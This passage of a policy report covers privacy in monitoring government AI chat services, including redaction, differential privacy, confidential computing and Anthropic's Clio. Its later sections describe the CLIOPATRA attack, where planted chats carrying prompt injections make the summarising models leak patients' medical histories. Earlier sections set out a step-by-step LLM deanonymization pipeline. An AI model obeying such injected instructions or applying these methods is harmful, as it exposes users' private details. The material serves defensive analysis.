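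People don't agree on what to remove either. When Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 participants to redact documents, the participants matched the official labels for 89.4% of the mandatory details but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. The chemotherapy and the vet in Aldmoor are context-dependent details. A better model won't settle such cases, so the team has to write down which details its reviewers need and test the software against that list.

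Another option is to replace details with realistic false ones. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) describes a system that did this for 1,000 tutoring transcripts. A language model looked for details that an earlier redaction had missed or removed by mistake, and wrote substitutes that fitted the conversation. People checked its work and corrected the instructions. Substitutes keep a text readable, and a reader who sees a real name the software missed can't easily tell that it's real. But substitutes can change the correct answer to a question. If the software swaps an English town for a Scottish one, the writer may appear to be asking about a different disability benefit.

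### Identifying people from text without names

Even removing every name and number from a question may not hide who wrote it, because a few ordinary facts can single a person out. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of the US population. Identifying someone from free text used to take a skilled investigator hours, which protected most people because nobody would spend that long on them.

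Language models have made it much cheaper to identify people from text that has had their names removed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links, then an AI agent that could search the web tried to identify the person from the summary. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

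They also tried the agent on text much closer to a redacted chat log. Anthropic had published transcripts of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about their work, with some identifying details removed. The researchers ran the agent on the transcripts of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. By the researchers' own judgement, it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. They acknowledge that its accuracy can't be fully verified.

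To test the method on a larger scale, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The attack had four steps:

1. A language model extracted facts about each person from their posts.
2. Software converted the facts into numbers representing their meaning and found the 100 closest candidates.
3. One model picked the likeliest candidate, and a stronger model compared the two profiles in detail.
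4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the attack discarded matches below a chosen threshold.

With the threshold set so that 99% of the matches were correct, the attack found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compared fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, found 0.1%.

These success rates are probably too high for the average person. As the researchers point out, someone who links an anonymous account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying very hard to hide. The researchers also had far more text for many of their subjects than a benefits assistant would have. Most single questions would contain very little that an attacker could use to identify someone.

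The attack identifies more people when it has more text to work with. In a separate test on people who discuss films on Reddit, it matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of matches correct. An account code that links a year of someone's questions therefore undoes some of the benefit of redaction, which is another reason to leave the code out of the reviewers' copy.

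An official can also identify the person behind a redacted question more easily than a stranger searching the web. The researchers found that matching worked better with fewer candidates, and a department may already have a short list, such as people in one district whose visas expired in May. Redaction makes casual recognition less likely and limits the harm if a log leaks, but a department shouldn't call a redacted log anonymous or assume it is safe to publish.

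### Filtering on the user's own device

On-device filtering means checking or altering a question on the user's phone or computer before sending it. An app could underline "Aldmoor" and "the vet" and offer to remove them. If the user accepts, the department never receives those words, so it can't leak them or hand them to another agency.

A filter on the user's phone usually has to run a smaller, weaker model. It also works before the service has answered, so if it removes "visa" from a question, it spoils the answer as well as the log. An attacker can alter the app or send questions to the server without it, so the filter can't protect the service from attacks, and checks for jailbreaks have to stay on the server.

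A filter that deletes details from a question may use the same detection software as one that reports the user, but a reporting filter sends what it finds to somebody else. With a deleting filter, the phone sends only the shortened question and nothing about what was removed. If developers made a deleting filter attach a "threat removed" label to the user's account code, it would become a reporting filter, and users probably wouldn't notice the update.

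Apple has built Communication Safety, a feature that tries to stop children sending and receiving nude pictures. It has also proposed, but not built, scanning meant to catch adults who share abuse images. A commenter quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, contrasts the two.

Apple announced a plan for a reporting system in August 2021. iPhones would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff could have seen versions of the matching photos and reported the user to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Apple argued that this was more private than scanning everyone's photos on its servers, because it would learn nothing about photos that didn't match.

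Security researchers objected strongly to scanning on the device, known as client-side scanning. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson and 13 colleagues, argues that it creates a risk for everyone while determined offenders can evade it. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises the researchers' view of it as bulk interception spread across every device. They worried most that once the software was on every phone, a government could order a company to search for other material. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. Those safeguards depended on Apple keeping its promise and on the law allowing it to. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022, as Tsai noted at the time.

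### Europe's argument over scanning messages

The same dispute has held up the EU's proposed child sexual abuse law, which opponents call Chat Control. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In practice, scanning these messages would have to happen on users' devices.

A temporary law let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. It expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament voted against extending it, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. In July, EU governments approved a new version that lasts until April 2028 and exempts encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)).

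Negotiators are still arguing over the permanent law. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known and new abuse images and for grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. Parliament wants searches aimed at specific people, approved in advance and limited to known images. The two sides had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, would drop the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warns that this could lead to client-side scanning. Governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, though Reuter thought a deal was far from certain.

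The case for scanning is that abuse images are evidence of crimes against real children. EU governments say voluntary detection helps identify victims, supports investigations and stops images spreading further, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, says matching known images works and preserves privacy. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), France expressed "serious concern" about exempting encrypted messages. This is a reasonable worry, since an offender can choose an encrypted app.

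Opponents reply that making scanning voluntary for companies doesn't make it voluntary for their users. The German Bar Association wants a judge to approve each search on the basis of concrete suspicion. Breyer (2026), a long-standing campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

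The argument for scanning is strongest for known images, because the software compares a picture with a fixed list and doesn't have to judge what anyone meant. A benefits assistant has no such list. A filter that reported dangerous questions would have to interpret people's words, as grooming detection does, and would be far more likely to report someone by mistake, such as a person angry about a late payment. A department that puts a filter on people's phones should therefore use it only to delete personal details, and should publish the code so that outsiders can check this.

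### Servers that the operator can't look into

Confidential computing is an attempt to give users of a powerful model in a data centre some of the privacy they would have if the model ran on their phone. The hardware protects data while the server works on it, and the server proves to the user's device which software it is running, which is called attestation.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company protects personal details in AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone first checks the server's attestation, then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can open it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The server answers the request, then deletes it. The server has no general-purpose logging, and engineers cannot access it remotely, even during an outage. Only types of record that Apple has specified and audited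 beforehand can leave the server.

Outsiders can verify a good deal of this. Apple promises to publish every version of the server software and list each one in a public log, where removing an entry would be detectable. An iPhone will refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. Researchers can therefore inspect the same software that handles real requests, though Apple publishes the source code for only some security-critical parts. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design far better than many others. It also pointed out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing when a model answers questions, but not if it used the requests to train a model.

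Google launched a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google says that users' data is "not accessible to anyone else, not even Google", as quoted by The Hacker News (2025). It hired the security firm NCC Group to check the design, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the overall architecture followed by a closer look at selected parts. NCC Group judged its coverage reasonable but noted gaps for several components, including the relay that hides users' addresses and the handling of crash records, which can contain whatever the server was processing when it failed. An audit also checks a system at only one point in time, whereas Apple's phones check the software before each request.

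Both approaches still require trust in the hardware. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server places a device between its processor and memory to extract secret keys. According to SecurityWeek, the attack works against Intel's and AMD's protections, and attackers can also use the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem.

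Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running some requests in Google's data centres on Intel and Nvidia chips. In addition to using those chips' protections, Apple says it keeps a tamper-evident list of the hardware and requires proof from at least two independent suppliers for the most sensitive components. These measures should make an attack harder, but the companies still have to guard the buildings.

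A government service has an additional problem because its users may want protection from the state, which runs it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) raised the possibility that a chip manufacturer could be compelled to share access. In principle, a government could compel it to do so. Sealed hardware would still be much better than an ordinary database, since an official couldn't simply search it. GOV.UK Chat currently keeps the questions from Anthropic but not from the department.

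Sealing the server would also change how staff monitor it. A jailbreak check could run inside and release only a daily count of failures. But if a new kind of attack succeeded, developers couldn't read the conversation unless they had designed the server to release it. They could let the server release a small redacted sample, which would have all the weaknesses of redaction. Or they could release only totals and summaries, though these can still reveal something about a person when few people asked about the same thing.

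## Counting problems with differential privacy

An exact total can reveal what one person asked. Suppose an office publishes a count of questions from one district that mention suicidal thoughts, and on Monday the count is 7. On Tuesday a user opts out, the office deletes that user's questions, and the count falls to 6. Anyone who knows who opted out can now guess that this person mentioned suicidal thoughts.

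Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an organisation releases. Organisations usually achieve it by adding a random number, called noise, to each result before releasing it. If the office had done this, the noise alone could have caused a fall from 7 to 6, or a rise.

Researchers first defined differential privacy in 2006. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published final guidance on it, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST intends the guidance to help organisations judge sellers' claims, such as a promise that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the data.

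### What the definition promises

Take two logs, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra question. An algorithm M, which turns a log into a published result, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if this holds for every such pair, in either order, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 1, with δ at zero, adding or removing a question can't make any result more than about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's question is in the count could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result. They could be at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1, but almost certain at ε = 10.

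Delta (δ) allows for a small chance that the protection fails. It has to be tiny, because an office with a log of 1,000,000 questions could publish a randomly chosen one in full and still satisfy the definition with a δ of one in a million. The two methods below both have a δ of zero.

According to the draft guidance (Near and Darais, 2023), differential privacy promises that the result will be "about the same whether or not you contribute your data". The result can still reveal information about groups. If a monthly report showed a surge of questions from taxi drivers about undeclared cash, the tax office might inspect taxi drivers, including some who had never used the assistant.

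### When a trusted office adds the noise

The hypothetical service described earlier receives 1,000,000 questions a month, of which 20 are dangerous. Suppose for now that the office holding the log can count these 20 perfectly and wants to publish the count at ε = 1 while protecting each individual question.

One question can change the count by at most 1. The office adds a random number x from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

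f(x) = (1/2s) · e^(−|x|/s), where s = (largest change one question can cause) / ε

Here s = 1/1 = 1. This satisfies the definition because changing the true count by 1 changes the noise needed to produce any given figure by at most 1, so the likelihood of publishing that figure changes by a factor of at most e¹. For example, to publish a figure close to 22, the office must add noise of about 2 if the true count is 20, or about 1 if it is 21. The likelihoods are in the ratio e⁻² to e⁻¹, so the figure is about 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 21.

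The variance of this distribution, which is the average squared error, is 2s². The typical error (the standard deviation) is its square root:

√(2 · 1²) ≈ 1.4

In 95% of months the error is less than 3, so the office would usually publish a figure between 17 and 23 when the true count is 20. A rise from 20 to 40 would be obvious. The typical error would stay at 1.4 even if the service received ten million questions, because the office adds noise only once.

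Detectors' mistakes affect the count far more than the added noise does, so leaving out the noise would hardly help the team. The first detector in the earlier example flagged about 5,000 harmless questions a month, a number that would vary by about 70 through chance alone. Twenty extra dangerous questions would be too few to notice even if the office added no noise. A second automatic check left about 16 correct flags and 100 false ones. If the number of dangerous questions doubled, the total would rise by 16, but chance alone would move it by about 10.

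### When each phone adds its own noise

The office needs the true count before it can add noise to it, so people who don't trust the office may want their own phones to add the noise first. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes this arrangement, which protects users even from whoever collects the data but gives less accurate totals. For a chatbot, it makes sense only if the user's question never reaches the office in readable form, for example because sealed hardware answers it.

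The simplest method is randomised response. Software on the phone decides whether a question is dangerous, then sends the true answer, yes or no, with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. A dangerous question produces a "yes" with probability p, and a harmless one with probability 1 − p. For ε = 1, the first probability can be at most e times the second:

p / (1 − p) = e, so p = e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.731

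Each phone therefore sends a false report about 27% of the time. If T of the n questions are dangerous, the office should expect this many "yes" reports:

expected R = p·T + (1 − p)·(n − T)

It can rearrange this to estimate T from the number R that it actually receives:

estimate of T = (R − (1 − p)·n) / (2p − 1)

Each report has a variance of p(1 − p), or about 0.197. Over 1,000,000 independent reports the variance adds up to about 197,000, so R typically varies by the square root of that, about 443. Dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.462, gives the typical error of the estimate:

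443 / 0.462 ≈ 960

With no dangerous questions, the office would expect 268,941 "yes" reports. With 20, it would expect about nine more, too few to notice in a number that varies by 443. Collecting more data helps very slowly, because the extra reports grow in proportion to time while the error grows with the square root of time. At this rate, the office would have to wait more than 750 years for the extra reports to reach twice the typical error.

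The same error matters little for a common subject. If 200,000 of the questions were about Universal Credit, an error of 960 would be less than 0.5% of that count, but it is 48 times the number of dangerous questions.

Raising epsilon reduces the error, but the phones then report the truth almost every time:

| Epsilon | False reports from each phone | Typical error, phones add noise | Typical error, office adds noise |
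|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | about 10,000 | 14 |
| 1 | 27% | 960 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 83 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 18 | 0.2 |

Even at ε = 8, when a phone sends a false report only once in about 3,000 questions, the error is nearly as large as the 20 questions the office is looking for.

Jailbreak attempts are common enough to count this way. GOV.UK Chat's pilots recorded about one for every 52 questions. At that rate, a million questions would include roughly 19,000 attempts, and an error of 960 would be about 5%. But this count, like the jailbreak check itself, has to happen on the server, where the attacker can't reach it.

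### Spending the budget

Random noise averages out if people can see enough noisy versions of the same result. If the office released Monday's figure 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the average would typically be within 0.14 of the true figure. Each release therefore uses up some of the privacy budget. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) applies a simple rule to chatbot data, under which two analyses that each have a budget of ε have a combined budget of 2ε.

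Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 therefore have a total ε of 12 for any question that appears in all of them. This would happen if a service kept questions for 12 months, as GOV.UK Chat does, and published a count of its whole log every month. At ε = 12, one question could make a set of results about 163,000 times as likely, so the guarantee would limit very little. If each report covered only new questions, each question's total would stay at 1. But someone who asked one question every month would still appear in all twelve reports, for a total of 12.

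Protecting a person requires more noise than protecting a single question. Someone who asks ten questions a month could change that month's count by 10, so the office would need ten times as much noise, and the typical error would rise from 1.4 to 14. The office would also have to stop counting each person's questions after the tenth, because otherwise one user could change the count by more than 10.

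Counting accounts that sent at least one dangerous question requires less noise than counting the questions, because each account can change the count by at most 1, however many questions it sends. If the office wants to limit each person's total privacy loss for the year to ε = 1, it can divide that budget equally among its reports. Twelve monthly reports would get 1/12 each and have a typical error of 17, which is useless for a count of about 20. Four quarterly reports would get 1/4 each and have a typical error of 5.7, which is tolerable for a count of up to 60. A team looking for rare problems should therefore report less often.

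Counting accounts does require an account code while the software is counting, but the office can delete the code afterwards.

These choices make an epsilon on its own nearly meaningless. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* calls the choice of what to protect at least as important as the choice of epsilon. A supplier that offers "ε = 1" may be protecting one question, one day's questions or everything a person ever asks. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes an approach that guarantees a chosen level of protection to 99% of users and weaker protection to the most active 1%. In a benefits assistant, that 1% would probably include people with long illnesses and people with disputed claims.

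Once the office has added the noise, it can round the result, chart it or give it to another department without using more of the privacy budget, as long as it doesn't use the log again. But it shouldn't change every negative count to zero, because the average of many small counts would then be too high.

No formula gives the right epsilon. Gary Howarth, who worked on the guidance, told NIST that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". A team can at least decide how large a rise it needs to notice, then choose the smallest epsilon that lets it detect that rise.

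### What a noisy count can't do

Adding noise to a report does not protect the log behind it. Near and Darais warn that a leak of the raw data would completely cancel the privacy guarantee, and noise in a chart does not limit what staff with access to the log can learn. Noise is most useful when totals are shared outside the team, or when the software counts each question and immediately deletes it.

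The most important limit of differential privacy for safety monitoring is that it can show a problem is growing but is designed not to show who asked a particular question. The definition rules out any result that is far more likely with one person's question in the log than without it, and a result naming the person who made a threat would be of that kind. If OpenAI had only had a noisy count of violent conversations in June 2025, Van Rootselaar's account would have raised the count by about one.

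The reports from individual phones are no better for this purpose. Of roughly 269,000 "yes" reports in the example, about 15 would come from dangerous questions. An investigator who followed up every "yes" would visit about 18,000 people for each one who had asked a dangerous question.

A noisy count can't replace checks on individuals, but it can be enough for a team that only needs to know whether attacks or wrong answers are becoming more common.

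### The dispute over the 2020 US census

The best-known government use of differential privacy is the 2020 US census. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person. From 1990, the Bureau protected privacy partly by swapping some households' records between places. But its tests found that over 52 million people in the 2010 census could be re-identified, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made re-identification easier.

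Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) explains that the Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress. It did add noise to the detailed local figures that states use to draw voting districts, with a total epsilon of 19.61, far above the values in the examples here. In the worst case, which combines every table, that epsilon would let one person's record make a result over 300 million times as likely.

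Most of the complaints were about accuracy. An error of five people hardly matters in a city but can badly distort the figures for a village of 40. Early tests alarmed many users of the data, and Alabama sued to block the method. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that the Bureau made adjustments after criticism from experts. Alabama's case ended without blocking the method, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy figures. That shows the figures were usable, but it's weak evidence that they were accurate, since mapmakers had no other census figures.

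On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees both the Census Bureau and NIST, banned noise, including swapping, from the Bureau's statistics. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes "coarsening", such as rounding numbers or merging small areas, the preferred method and allows the agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. A spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples.

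The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls the order a positive shift but acknowledges that it can reduce the detail available for small places and groups. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) fears that the Bureau may be unable to publish data for some counties with only a couple of hundred people. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) says that even critics of the 2020 method are worried. John Abowd, who led the change to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, expects most mapmakers to find coarsened data unusable.

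Rounding can be less accurate than adding noise. Rounding a count to the nearest 10 produces a typical error of about 2.9, twice that of Laplace noise at ε = 1. The advantage of rounding is that anyone can understand it.

Coarsened figures can also reveal private information. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, illustrates this with breweries and bottling companies in two small towns. In a simpler case, residents of three towns asked 6, 4 and 1 questions about expired visas. If an office publishes only the totals for each pair of towns (10, 7 and 5), anyone can add them and halve the result to get the overall total of 11, then subtract the first pair's 10 to find that the third town had exactly one such question.

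Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who pioneered differential privacy, attributes the order to politics. The post quotes the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, objecting that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from the census. This objection is to the privacy protection itself, so better accuracy wouldn't answer it.

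The order has already disrupted the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey of how people live. In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 results, and The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, said the order directly caused the delay. The results came out on 29 October and were the survey's first release under the new policy, according to Census State Data Centers (2026). On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the five-year figures in January 2027.

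The published 2020 figures remain as they are. The Bureau plans to show the public a trial version of its new 2030 census method in mid-2027, and to move the yearly survey fully to the new method by 2029. A new president could revoke the order before the 2030 count.

In 2025, America First Legal filed a separate lawsuit to force the Bureau to issue new 2020 results. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* records that a federal court dismissed it in February 2026 because it came too late, then dismissed a revised version in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the direct stake a court requires. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court. The docket, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), listed the case for the justices' private conference on 13 November and showed no ruling by late that month. The appeal may not settle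 anything about noise. In the government's brief, *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues ask the court only about the deadline and about standing to challenge imputation, the Bureau's method of estimating how many people it failed to reach.

The Commerce order applies to only two statistical agencies, so it wouldn't stop another US agency from adding noise to counts from its own AI assistant.

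## Summarising conversations without reading them one by one

A noisy count works only for a problem the team has already thought to count. If hundreds of people ask a benefits assistant about a scam letter that nobody in the department has heard of, their questions will probably end up under "other". Someone normally has to read conversations to find out what "other" contains. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have each built systems that still inspect content, but a language model reads the conversations and staff see only the resulting topics.

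### From a chat to a topic

Anthropic's system, Clio, is the best documented. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. For the earlier question from someone with epilepsy whose employer had cut their hours, the main steps would go roughly like this:

1. **Description.** A small, cheap model reads the conversation and writes a sentence or two about what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details. It might write, "The user asked whether a person with a health condition can claim a benefit after losing working hours."
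2. **Grouping.** Software converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning, then puts descriptions with similar meanings in the same group.
3. **Removal of small groups.** Clio discards any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. **Summary.** A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each group, along with some from neighbouring groups for contrast. It writes a short title and a two-sentence summary, again with instructions to omit private details.
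5. **Privacy check.** A model rates each summary from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio deletes the ones that score too low.

Analysts then browse the remaining groups on a map or in a tree of broad and narrow topics. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. At that rate, the hypothetical service could summarise its 1,000,000 monthly questions for roughly $500.

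To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, with topics they knew in advance. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. On a similar set about harmful subjects, which matter more for safety monitoring, accuracy was 84%. They think it was lower partly because Claude was reluctant to write the harmful examples, which made them less realistic.

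### What safety teams learned, and which protections they turned off

In September 2024, Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), no single conversation broke the company's rules, so checking them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Together, they showed that someone was running a network of automated accounts to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the network.

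Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's existing detectors. They flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, apparently because CVs contain so much personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about monsters' combat statistics. They often missed sexually explicit text when users asked to have it translated. A benefits service could use the same method to find similar mistakes, such as a threat detector that flags people who describe a violent partner.

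However, Tamkin and colleagues explain that the safety team's version of Clio keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets staff trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic needs to trace accounts so it can act against the people responsible. It limits access to a few authorised staff and doesn't ban anyone automatically on the basis of a Clio group. A department that cites Clio's privacy results to justify a similar investigation tool would be relying on tests of a different version.

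Summaries that protect privacy can't replace checks on individuals. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If 20 people in a million wrote something dangerous, the descriptions of their conversations would probably be scattered among larger groups or end up in a group small enough for Clio to discard.

The summaries can also make ordinary behaviour look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", because the instructions encourage the model to name harms clearly. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem in every one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so Anthropic advises against using group sizes to measure how common a harm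 is. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that such errors are hard to catch because researchers can't read the conversations behind a summary. An official who saw a group called "evade benefit rules" would also be unable to check that label against the conversations.

### How Anthropic measured privacy

Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations at different stages. About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the description step. None of the final summaries scored 3 or below.

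A score of 3, which is acceptable under this scale, covers details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. That may be reasonable for a chatbot with users worldwide. But in a town of 2,000 like Aldmoor, a summary about people whose visas ran out during cancer treatment could identify one person.

The rating model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples. Tamkin and colleagues created the examples it was supposed to reject by inserting fictional private details into summaries. The test measured how well the model detects private details that slip through by accident, but it included no deliberate attempts to get a particular person's details past the model.

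### An attack with planted chats

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a separate copy of Clio, without using Anthropic's live system or real patients' conversations. The researchers took 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection, and added an invented one describing a patient's symptoms and medical history. They repeated the test with 100 such invented chats.

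The attacker in these tests knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, as a relative or colleague might, and tried to identify the patient's disease from a list of possibilities. The attacker could add chats to the pool and read the finished summaries, but couldn't see anyone else's conversation.

The copy discarded groups of fewer than 50 chats, so the attacker planted 49 to make a group of 50 with the patient's chat. The planted chats resembled the patient's closely enough that the software would often group them all together. The attacker also used prompt injection, putting instructions in the planted chats that the models in later steps followed as if they came from the operator. These instructions made the summary include the medical history.

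Planting exactly 49 chats also let the attacker tell whether the attack had worked. If the patient's chat didn't join them, the group was too small and no summary appeared. If a summary did appear, the patient's chat was almost certainly in it. The attacker could therefore wait for a summary before drawing any conclusion about the patient, and be confident in it.

When the copy ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, the attacker gave an answer for 65% of the patients, and 98.4% of those answers were right. With the Gemma, LLaMA and Claude models, the attacker answered for between 17% and 20% of the patients and was always right. Claude had the lowest rate, at 17%, and is the fairest guide to Anthropic's system because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone would have given the right disease for fewer than a quarter of the same patients.

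The attack works less often in a larger pool, where the planted chats are less likely to be grouped with the patient's. When Annamalai and colleagues tested this with Claude, an attacker who knew five symptoms learned the disease of 26% of targeted patients in a pool of 1,000 chats, 8% in a pool of 10,000 and 2% in a pool of 100,000. GOV.UK Chat received about 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks in the app, so a summary of that period would have been closest to the 10,000-chat case, though its questions are shorter and cover fewer subjects than WildChat's.

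In a smaller test on coding chats, the attacker also extracted secret access keys, which work like passwords, from 56 of 100 conversations.

### Why several layers failed together

Designers add layers of protection because they expect one layer to catch what another misses. If each of four layers missed 10% of leaks, and they failed independently, one leak in 10,000 would get through. That calculation is reasonable for accidental leaks, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who writes text specifically to get past all four layers.

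The layers also had weaknesses that didn't depend on clever wording. Even without an attack, the Claude model that wrote the descriptions left the disease in 49 of 100 of them. It had been told to remove identifying details, and an illness alone doesn't identify anyone. A minimum group size also offers little protection if one person can supply nearly the whole group. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, notes in *Research highlight* that researchers have known about this kind of weakness for decades.

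The final privacy check performed worst. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on 163 summaries from which the attacker had correctly extracted a disease, and it didn't reject any of them. It gave more than half of them the top score, partly because they contained no names and because many people share an age and gender. But a neighbour who read that a 47-year-old man with breathing trouble had a history of lung cancer could tell who he was, even if a stranger couldn't.

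A human reviewer might have noticed something odd about these summaries, so Annamalai and colleagues also tested a disguised attack, in which the summary appeared to concern an unrelated, harmless request. With Claude, the disguised attack worked about as often as the open one, and only about 15% of the resulting summaries still mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms.

### Anthropic's response and its outside audit

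Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice but acknowledged the general risk. It said it was exploring better filters for the descriptions and summaries, and tighter limits on who could use Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that better filters will be enough, because an attacker can adapt to them.

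In August 2026, Anthropic announced that research teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic's staff read every summary, edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, some because they described ways around its safeguards, and then published the rest.

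Anthropic also gave the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's summary repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy breach but plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

The audit couldn't test the CLIOPATRA attack because an attacker has to plant chats before the system runs, and the specialists received finished summaries. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, now have a reason and an opportunity to plant chats. They think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today.

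Anthropic's report did partly consider this, although they write that it didn't. Its appendix discusses planted conversations and calls the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". According to Anthropic, an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or its dates, and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. The report discusses dishonest researchers separately, but doesn't consider a dishonest researcher who plants conversations. A researcher who helped design a study would know the question and might be able to guess the dates. METR's study, for example, needed conversations from before and after the release of a new model.

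Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's defence. If a study samples 1% of all conversations, an attacker can plant 5,000 chats to get about 50 included, but can't change the 99% chance that the target's chat is left out. A department could summarise every question at little expense, but it would then lose this protection.

Desfontaines criticises Anthropic for presenting Clio's design as safe in itself, without saying what kind of attacker it could withstand. But he adds in a footnote that Clio may not need a formal guarantee in practice, because Anthropic samples the data, probably controls access well and doesn't share the data publicly. That is a good argument for a tool that only a few employees use, but a weaker one for summaries that leave the company. Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that it may share such findings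 with the public, and since August anyone has been able to download the summaries from the three studies.

### Urania: summaries with a formal limit

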